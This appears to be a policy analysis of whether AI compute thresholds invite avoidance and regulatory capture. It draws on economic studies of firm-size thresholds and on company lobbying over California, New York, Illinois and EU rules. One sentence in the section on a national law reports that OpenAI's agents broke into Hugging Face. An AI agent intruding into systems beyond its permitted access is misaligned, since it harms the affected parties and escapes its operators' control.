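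This change affects what a threshold should count. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5's pre-training was also below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, could have missed it. The Illinois law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That answers part of Hooker's objection, but none of the five thresholds counts the compute a model uses while it works out an answer. A developer can therefore still make a model more capable by increasing that compute, without getting any closer to the threshold.

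Developers can also combine models. Harned describes an experiment in which six open-weight models built on one another's answers. Together they beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on a test of instruction-following, and no single training run had to cross a threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, is a bigger problem for the EU. Harned suggests that a company could train the large model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the small one there.

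In the EU, training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, including its performance on tests. It could designate a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and rivaled OpenAI's best released reasoning model in early 2025. The American state laws give officials no such power, so California would need a new law to place the same duties on R1.

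## What size thresholds have done in other industries

Compute thresholds are too new to show how companies will react to them, but older thresholds in other industries offer some guidance. For decades, France has placed extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. The United States exempts small listed companies from some of its securities rules. Economists have used both to estimate how many firms stay small on purpose and what this costs. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, exempts small companies from very little.

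### How economists measure bunching

If firms avoid a threshold, unusually many will be just below it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the counts at sizes well away from the threshold and extending it through the sizes nearby. The difference between the actual count and the curve is the excess below the threshold or the shortfall above it.

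Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, published counts that suit a small example. They cover French firms from 1994 to 2000 and add the years together, so most firms appear more than once. The expected counts below are a simple calculation from their figures. They assume that the number of firms falls with the square of firm size, which is roughly the pattern among larger French firms, and they set the height of the curve by the firms with 41 to 46 employees:

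expected count at n employees = 14.78 million / n²

| Employees | Observed firms | Expected firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 7,841 | 6,692 | +1,149 |
| 48 | 8,916 | 6,416 | +2,500 |
| 49 | 9,916 | 6,157 | +3,759 |
| 50 | 4,140 | 5,913 | −1,773 |
| 51 | 3,097 | 5,683 | −2,586 |
| 52 | 3,130 | 5,467 | −2,337 |

There are about 7,400 more firms with 47 to 49 employees than the curve predicts, an excess of 38%, and about 6,700 fewer with 50 to 52. Above 52, the counts stay below the curve instead of soon returning to it, as they would if firms had merely stopped at 49 rather than growing to 51 or 52. At 59 employees, the curve predicts about 4,250 firms, but the records contain 2,344. Part of that gap is probably an error in the curve. The counts hardly fall between 41 and 46 employees, where they should drop by about a fifth, so the excess may begin below 47 and make the expected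 figures too high.

Economists can work out what a rule costs firms from how they bunch just below its size threshold. A firm that would earn slightly more with 51 employees will stop at 49 to avoid even cheap duties, while one that would do best with 70 will stop at 49 only if the duties are very expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains the logic of a study of American companies in these terms, saying that a rule that cost nothing would cause no bunching and an expensive one would cause a lot.

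### France's duties at 50 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees took on new duties, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and following a special procedure if it dismissed ten or more people. Many firms put off reaching that size. Gourio and Roys found that 34% of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 and 11% of firms with 59.

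Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost. They reasoned that without the rule, the number of firms would fall with size along a single straight line on logarithmic scales. The actual line breaks at 50 workers and resumes lower, which suggests that the cost of the duties rises with each additional worker. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor.

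Firms that report 49 employees don't all seem to be lying about their size or splitting themselves in two. Some may be splitting, since the drop at 50 is less pronounced when Garicano and colleagues combine the firms in each business group. But independent firms show the drop too, and firms just below the line invest more per worker and use longer hours, as they would if they really were short of staff.

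The two studies disagree about whether the cost of reaching 50 employees is mostly one-time or ongoing. Gourio and Roys estimated that a firm pays about one employee's yearly wage once, when it first reaches 50, mostly to learn the rules, and then a tax of only 0.04% of payroll. They pointed out that 2.57 times as many firms had 47 to 49 employees as had 50 to 52, but that the ratio was only 1.13 among firms that had once had more than 55. Garicano and colleagues replied that firms that had passed 50 in the previous five years were still unusually likely to stay at exactly 49.

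The disagreement matters for the capture objection because it is about which firms the rule burdens most. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost a firm with 50 employees about 0.4% of its wage bill and a firm with 1,000 employees about 2.2%. Gourio and Roys estimate that the first payment alone is 2% of a year's wages for the smaller firm and 0.1% for the larger one. The duties above a compute threshold, such as writing a safety plan, are closer to Gourio and Roys's pattern, in which the smaller firm bears the proportionally larger burden.

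Both studies suggest that bunching itself does little damage to the economy. Garicano and colleagues put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages were free to fall. Of that 1.3%, only 0.02 percentage points are lost because workers are in the wrong firms. Nearly all the rest is what firms spend on the duties, and some of that spending may buy things that employees or the public value. The 3.4% figure also includes the output lost with about 140,000 jobs, which disappear because wages can't fall far enough. Gourio and Roys estimated that abolishing the rule would raise output by about 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, and not at all if that number could adjust. Neither study measured the benefits of the duties.

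Garicano and colleagues find that small firms gain from the rule. If wages are flexible, small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because the duties reduce large firms' demand for workers and so lower the wages that all firms pay. Large firms' profits and total wages both fall by more than 1%. This is nearly the reverse of what the capture objection predicts. But the model doesn't include the possibility that a large firm gains because its rivals' costs rise, so its results couldn't have shown that effect.

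Gourio and Roys also calculated that if France applied the duties to every firm, the number of firms would fall by almost 8% and output by 2.5%. They concluded that the threshold is "perhaps not such a bad policy".

### Innovation near the line

A firm that doesn't want to grow has less reason to innovate. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen tested this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, using data on 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with one dipped just below 50 employees.

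The dip could have other causes, so the study also examined how firms responded when their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. When Chinese car imports boomed, for example, a firm that already exported cars to China gained a bigger market. Among about 20,000 exporting manufacturers, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, and the estimate suggests that they patented less than before. This is the best evidence in these studies that a threshold can discourage a particular firm from using an opportunity.

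Aghion and colleagues then estimated that the rule lowered innovation across the whole economy by about 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of this came from larger firms that had less to gain from growing further, and only a small part from firms staying at 49 employees to avoid the rule. The economy-wide estimate therefore depends much more on their model than the result for firms near the threshold does. They do have some supporting evidence, since patenting rises more slowly with firm size above 50 employees, and they found no similar change in British or American data.

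The duties seemed to discourage only minor inventions, presumably because a firm with an important one expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and will accept the duties anyway. A compute threshold might likewise discourage models slightly above it without stopping a developer that plans a much larger one.

### Small listed companies in the United States

Many rules in American securities law depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. A company with a float of at least $75 million has generally had to pay an auditor to check its internal financial controls. A company near a threshold can keep its float down by borrowing money instead of selling new shares, though borrowing may be a worse way to raise money.

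Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies clearly bunched below several of these thresholds. They compared the cost to companies of an awkward financial structure with the cost of the rules it let them avoid. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median company 4.1% of its market value, which would be about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The version they published in 2024 concentrates on three thresholds and estimates the cost of each rule separately, the lowest being 1.2%.

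The costs affected private companies' decisions to list their shares more than listed companies' decisions to delist. AI rules could likewise discourage would-be challengers more than they drive out existing ones. But Ewens and colleagues found that the rules for listed companies explain only a small part of the fall in their number. If there are fewer AI challengers in a few years, critics should be just as careful before blaming a threshold.

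### Rules that apply to nearly everyone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, excuses companies with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but most of its duties apply to companies of any size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the leading vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

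The vendors that Google and Facebook owned gained market share. A small advertising company lost business even if it complied fully, because a cautious website would drop it and keep Google. A compute threshold wouldn't cause this directly, because it gives a model's customers no duties. But customers might prefer a large developer if they thought a small one was more likely to break the law.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. The 17% rise is therefore good evidence that a privacy law can favor large companies, though it only weakly supports a permanent effect across a whole market.

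Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a larger effect among phone apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the drop in new apps may be the greater loss. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so releasing fewer of them means missing some successful ones. The GDPR affected apps around the world at the same time, so it is hard to find a comparable unaffected group, and other changes in the store may explain part of the decline.

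The GDPR studies show what can happen without a size threshold, but not the effect of having one. Together with Gourio and Roys's calculation, they suggest that a government that imposes duties on AI developers should keep an exemption for small ones.

An exemption can leave middle-sized companies in the worst position. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) used workers' jobs and the tasks those jobs involve to estimate how much of their wage bills American workplaces spent on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34%. The share rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Exemptions for small firms and economies of scale for large ones would produce this pattern. The figures cover only wages, so they leave out costs such as equipment or a model developer's spending on outside tests.

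### What carries over to AI

An AI developer can choose how much compute to use for each model, and it gives up less by staying below a threshold than a French manufacturer does. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls roughly with the 0.05 power of its training compute. By that rule, using 20% less compute raises the loss by only about 1%. Under the assumption that Garicano and colleagues use, a French firm with 20% fewer employees would produce about 16% less. Developers planning models slightly above a threshold should therefore be more willing than French firms to scale back to stay below it.

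By the same arithmetic, a developer that holds back once gives up very little, and so do its customers. A developer that stayed below the threshold for years would lose much more, because its rivals' models would keep growing and it would have to make up the whole difference with better methods.

Few developers spend long near a compute threshold, however. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rule held back firms that would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees, almost a fifth more than 49. Employment in the average French firm in Gourio and Roys's data grew by about 0.8% a year, and at that pace a firm would need more than 20 years to cross the gap, though many firms grow or shrink much faster in any one year. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, which covers the same gap in about six weeks, so a leading developer's next model will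 normally jump over it.

The developers that might stay below the threshold are the ones with tight budgets, such as a university group or a small company that builds one model at a time. The French results are most relevant to these developers. More of them will come within reach of a fixed threshold every year, because reaching it keeps getting cheaper.

Compliance costs are highest relative to training costs at the EU's lower threshold, so small developers near it are the best place to look for bunching. The American states' revenue condition makes bunching much less likely there, because a company would have to turn away paying customers to stay under $500 million a year. Few fast-growing companies would do that to save even $15 million in compliance costs.

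If Gourio and Roys are right that most of the cost comes from learning the rules, a government could reduce bunching below the threshold without moving it. It could publish a template safety plan and answer a newcomer's questions before training begins. That would help less with AI than with works councils, because an AI developer has to test every new model.

### Looking for bunching at 10²⁵ FLOP

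Public data probably cover too few models to show whether developers already keep models below a compute threshold. The French researchers had nearly 10,000 observations of firms with exactly 49 employees, while Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has only 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose developers would normally release an average of four models a year trained with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of 20, so even a doubling would be weak evidence that developers were deliberately staying under a 10²⁵ threshold. Many of the compute figures are also estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two. A model that a developer had kept to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could easily appear in the data as 4 × 10²⁴, or as 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

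The known models below the threshold show little sign of avoidance. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was not far below it, but came out almost a year before the EU's duties for such models began. The Swiss model Apertus was well below it, and its developers may have stopped there whatever the law required, because it was a public project with a fixed allocation of supercomputer time.

The European Commission could get better evidence, because developers of general-purpose models have to document the computing power they used, even below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can ask for the documents. A cluster of reported totals between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ would suggest that developers were staying below the threshold on purpose, especially if it appeared after August 2025 and only among models on sale in Europe. Internal plans showing that a developer cut a run short to avoid the duties would be stronger evidence.

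### Distortion without capture

None of these studies shows that large firms arranged for the rules. Firms would cluster at 49 employees whether lawmakers chose 50 to please industry, to please unions, or because it was a round number.

Large firms probably didn't capture the French threshold. It dates from 1946, when a left-leaning parliament extended works councils from firms with 100 employees to firms with 50. The demand for the councils came mainly from the labor movement, although large firms, which already had to have them, might have welcomed seeing the duty imposed on smaller rivals. In the United States, small companies campaigned against the audit of internal controls, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with a public float below $75 million, so any capture of that rule was by small companies.

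The GDPR is the most instructive case for AI. Google and Facebook were among the American companies that lobbied to weaken it during drafting, yet their vendors gained market share when it took effect. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that isn't capture, because the companies hadn't sought the rule that helped them, but any small advertising company that lost its customers was harmed all the same.

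## What AI companies have lobbied for

Companies can gain from a rule they fought, as Google and Facebook did with the GDPR, so their letters to lawmakers and political donations are better evidence of what they wanted than whether they benefited. If compute thresholds protect incumbents, we would expect incumbents to ask for them. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, says leading AI companies often write AI regulation themselves.

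The best early evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale. That month OpenAI also proposed an international agency to inspect AI work above a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. It wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be exempt from licences and audits. But a year later OpenAI opposed the first major American bill with a compute threshold, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

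### Who supported and opposed the rules

| Measure | Support from companies | Opposition or criticism | Main changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Elon Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, many start-ups | Lawmakers dropped a new regulator and narrowed enforcement before any harm |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Trade groups, including one that represents Google and Meta | No mandatory audits, a higher revenue condition, lower penalties |
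| EU AI Act (2024) | A group of small technology companies wanted duties on the largest models | OpenAI and Mistral sought lighter duties | Binding duties stayed, with a partial open-source exemption |
| EU code of practice (2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign | The final code allows small companies simpler ways to comply |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, when the governor signed it | Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic criticized an earlier version | Lower penalties and no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |

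The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, so it has a financial stake in incumbents as well as challengers.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety plan for any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. At first, lawmakers made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption, requiring outside audits from 2028, and letting a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

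Anthropic then offered to support the bill if lawmakers weakened it. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) asked them to drop the new division and let each company decide what to put in its safety plan. The state could still punish a company that published no plan or lied about it. Otherwise, it would mostly have to wait until a catastrophe had happened. A court could then consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the developer was liable.

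Two of Anthropic's other requests would have helped smaller developers. It wanted officials to be able to raise the compute and cost thresholds, which would let the law cover fewer models. It also wanted fine-tuning to count as making a new model only if it cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Someone adapting a $1 billion model could then spend just under $100 million without taking on a developer's duties.

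A third request fits the capture objection better. Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it considered irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Such a rule could protect a challenger that rents chips from a competitor. But Anthropic also rented much of its computing power from larger companies and would have lost some protection itself, so the request alone doesn't show that it wanted to hurt rivals.

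State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the new version was about halfway between the old bill and the one it had proposed. The new version dropped the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers to another agency. Anthropic listed several requests that lawmakers had not met, such as a longer deadline for reporting incidents. The pricing section wasn't on that list, so lawmakers had probably deleted it. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it wasn't certain.

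The larger developers were less willing to compromise. OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 because it thought the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reports that Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor to veto the bill (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

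Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power at all. Lobbying may have influenced him, but the opponents also included more than a hundred start-ups and several members of Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems after the amendments.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence is good that a company sought the August amendments and helped cause them, but it is much harder to show that the amendments harmed the public. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so an inexperienced agency might make companies follow bad ones. A supporter of the original bill could answer that the amendments removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster. Either way, the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta counts against the claim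 that incumbents wanted this threshold to keep out rivals.

### How opponents narrowed SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. A September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

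Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so a company with $300 million in revenue would now be exempt from the expensive duties. The change did not help OpenAI or Anthropic, which were far above both thresholds. The old threshold would have served the two companies better if they had wanted to burden smaller competitors.

Anthropic supported the final bill. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. The law also resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047. Companies write their own safety plans, have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most serious incidents, and do not have to extend whistleblower protections to contractors. Anthropic may have influenced these provisions, but other companies also wanted lighter duties,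 and the governor's expert working group had recommended a law based on transparency.

The bill's listed opponents were mostly trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Three others, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, would have dropped their opposition if the bill were changed. Google and Meta belong to that association. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to let a company satisfy California's rules by following the EU's code of practice or a federal agreement.

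SB 53 is the best-documented case of industry weakening an American AI rule, because the committee attributes the changes to the opposition, although it doesn't identify which opponent asked for which change. Dropping the audits and keeping internal risk assessments confidential took away ways for outsiders to check developers' claims. This plausibly moved the law away from the public interest, which would make it corrosive capture. Other changes, such as an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, may have improved the bill.

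One amendment removed the attorney general's power to adjust who falls under the law, so only the legislature can now raise the compute threshold as more companies reach it. This could eventually burden smaller developers, but the same negotiations produced the higher revenue condition, which exempts most of them from the main duties.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The fight over the EU's AI Act also reversed the expected roles. *Time*'s *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reports that OpenAI told officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted duties on large models most strongly because they wanted to protect their own start-ups.

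Mistral was the start-up with the most at stake. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes how Cédric O, a former senior French official who had co-founded the company, lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. One expert interviewed for the study also described attempts to raise the compute threshold and broaden the open-source exemption.

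Mistral's lobbying mostly failed, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk and the company soon trained one above 10²⁵ FLOP. The DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, by contrast wanted duties on the largest models so that the companies building on them wouldn't have to do all the compliance work. Whatever a company's size, its view of a threshold can therefore depend on whether it buys or sells models.

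Mistral later signed the code of practice, but it had first joined dozens of European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. Signing isn't good evidence that a company wanted the rules, since the Act already imposed the duties and the code offered a simpler way to show compliance.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

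New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, disagreed. A later rewrite brought the act close to California's law, removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

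These changes weakened the act for every large developer and added the revenue exemption, which protects smaller competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but both still wanted a federal law. Their support is weak evidence of capture, because California had already adopted similar rules and one standard is cheaper to follow than two.

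Illinois's SB 315 went further than California's law by requiring a yearly independent audit, a duty that opponents had persuaded California to drop. Showing regulatory capture would require evidence that incumbents asked for the audit to hurt rivals. That motive is less likely because the revenue condition exempts most challengers.

Two California bills concern who checks AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state before doing certain audits. A leading developer might want a certifier that is lenient or that adopts the developer's own methods, but the bills' texts alone can't show that any company wanted either.

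### Seventeen interviews about capture

Public letters may not reflect what companies tell lawmakers in private. To learn more, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest were with researchers, advocacy groups and think tanks, four of them in Europe. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

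The experts most often pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions lawmakers consider. It came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. The high status of technology executives and influence through the media each came up in seven.

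Wei and colleagues found that most of these experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three said developers weren't seeking barriers to competitors yet because they hadn't made enough money from their products. Another thought barriers made little difference when training runs cost a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer described how a large company might want its existing practices written into law, so that rivals had to spend as much as it already did.

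The study helps identify ways to influence policy, but it can't establish that companies caused any particular rule. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so some may have mentioned channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The sample wasn't random, and the number of interviews in which a channel came up doesn't measure its influence. To show causation, researchers would need to trace a request into the text of a rule and exclude other explanations. Wei and colleagues explicitly don't claim that companies have captured American AI policy, and most of their interviewees didn't think this had happened.

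*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, and that they more often take advantage of existing rules. It also warns that a central AI regulator could come under pressure from other groups with something to lose, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies. A union that wanted to keep AI out of its members' jobs might favor a strict threshold as much as an incumbent would.

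The AI Accountability Lab study found that companies' most common arguments were about red tape, national interest and harm to innovation. These are mainly arguments for less regulation, which fits what Wei's experts feared.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional and state elections, through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants lighter regulation. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates. According to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million by the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also major donors.

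Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safety rules. Anthropic said the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year.

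| Spending or funds by mid-2026 | Groups for lighter regulation | Groups for safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on 2026 elections by late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Largest known company gift | None listed from OpenAI itself | $20 million from Anthropic |
| Held by Leading the Future at the end of June | $31.5 million | Not applicable |

The spending totals come from Fortune (2026), which used Transformer's count of federal filings. Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by then, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so it could still outspend its opponents before November. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group had also moved $20 million to two affiliated committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned website, lists $65 million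 in two of Meta's own committees, which had not yet spent anything.

The clearest contest was a New York congressional primary in which Bores was running. Leading the Future had made him its first target because of the RAISE Act. Fortune described the primary as the only race so far in which both sides had fought each other, and concluded that the companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections.

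OpenAI's president gave money to oppose strict rules, while Anthropic paid to defend them. If thresholds mainly protected incumbents, the leading companies should have been on the same side. The $125 million that Leading the Future planned to spend would cover more than eight years of thorough compliance at the $15 million a year assumed earlier, so its donors were presumably worried about stricter future rules or about costs to many companies at once.

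Donations show what the donors wanted, but they don't prove that the money changed a law. That would require evidence linking the money to a vote or an amendment, and a candidate may have held the same view before the donation.

### Sacks and Anthropic

The most prominent accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark, whose post on AI risk had provoked the attack, called it perplexing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

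Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single national standard but couldn't wait for Congress, and that it had supported SB 53 because the bill applied only to the largest companies. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* had earlier quoted him as saying he didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

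The exemption is Anthropic's best defense, but Amodei overstated it, because smaller developers above the compute threshold must still meet the lighter reporting requirements. His point about customers is weaker. Anthropic needs the start-ups that build apps on its models, but it could still profit from harming those that train competing models.

Sacks's claim about Anthropic's responsibility doesn't fit the record well either. Anthropic initially refused to support SB 1047 and criticized the first RAISE Act. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53 and may have made lawmakers elsewhere more willing to copy the bill, but that isn't enough to make the company mainly responsible.

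Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026 and warned that a federal AI agency would make models wait in long queues for approval. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies while helping smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the amount of compute that powerful models need.

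Sacks's warning about queues is reasonable if a law requires approval before release, but SB 53 and the other threshold laws now in force don't require it. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 despite its food safety rules. That shows regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a leading AI company, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market with about a dozen large developers.

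Anthropic's position on chips is more likely to harm rivals. Amodei wants to keep American chips out of Chinese data centers, which would make it harder for companies such as DeepSeek to compete. OpenAI has also sought measures against Chinese competitors, proposing in March 2025 that the United States and its closest partners ban AI models made in China.

These companies did ask the government to disadvantage their competitors, but they gave national security reasons. The US government began restricting chip exports to China in 2022 for its own reasons, and it loosened the controls in January 2026 despite Anthropic's objections. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, got much of what it wanted from that change.

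### A national law and a voluntary accord

OpenAI has partly returned to its 2023 position. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. OpenAI had also asked for federal regulation in its letter against SB 1047, so the call may reflect a long-held preference, the break-in, or both.

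A national law could weaken regulation or protect incumbents, depending on its details. If Congress replaced the Illinois audit with a milder duty and barred states from adding to it, large developers would have fewer obligations. If it kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the states' revenue condition, smaller developers would take on more obligations. OpenAI's call for a national law could count as capture only if OpenAI had sought one of these provisions and Congress adopted it.

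In *Welcome to the Machine*, Crews (2026), who writes for the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, criticizes an industrial policy that OpenAI published in April. He argues that research subsidies, standards boards and partnerships with government tend to favor a few dominant companies, and that reporting duties would fall hardest on small ones. His prediction is plausible, but most of the essay is about welfare programs and the size of government, and it doesn't connect a particular request from OpenAI to a rule that hurt a rival.

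On 29 September the White House announced an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. No company has to sign it and nobody can enforce it in court, so it doesn't exclude challengers by itself.

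The accord could still influence later laws. If Congress copied it, the six signers would already have the required committees and auditors, while a newcomer would have to set them up. Companies could also cite the accord as a reason not to legislate, and one expert in Wei's study listed self-regulation among the outcomes industry might seek. Lawmakers might equally use the accord as a tested set of duties to enforce.

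### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match that commitment. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

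Competition law is a serious obstacle to the second step. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five developers agreed not to release a better model for six months, their customers would have to wait, and none of the five would risk losing sales to the others. Prices might stay higher as a result.

A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies could try to argue that a short pause for safety tests is different, and sharing information about a dangerous flaw is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Their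 lawyers would still want Congress or the antitrust authorities to approve the plan first.

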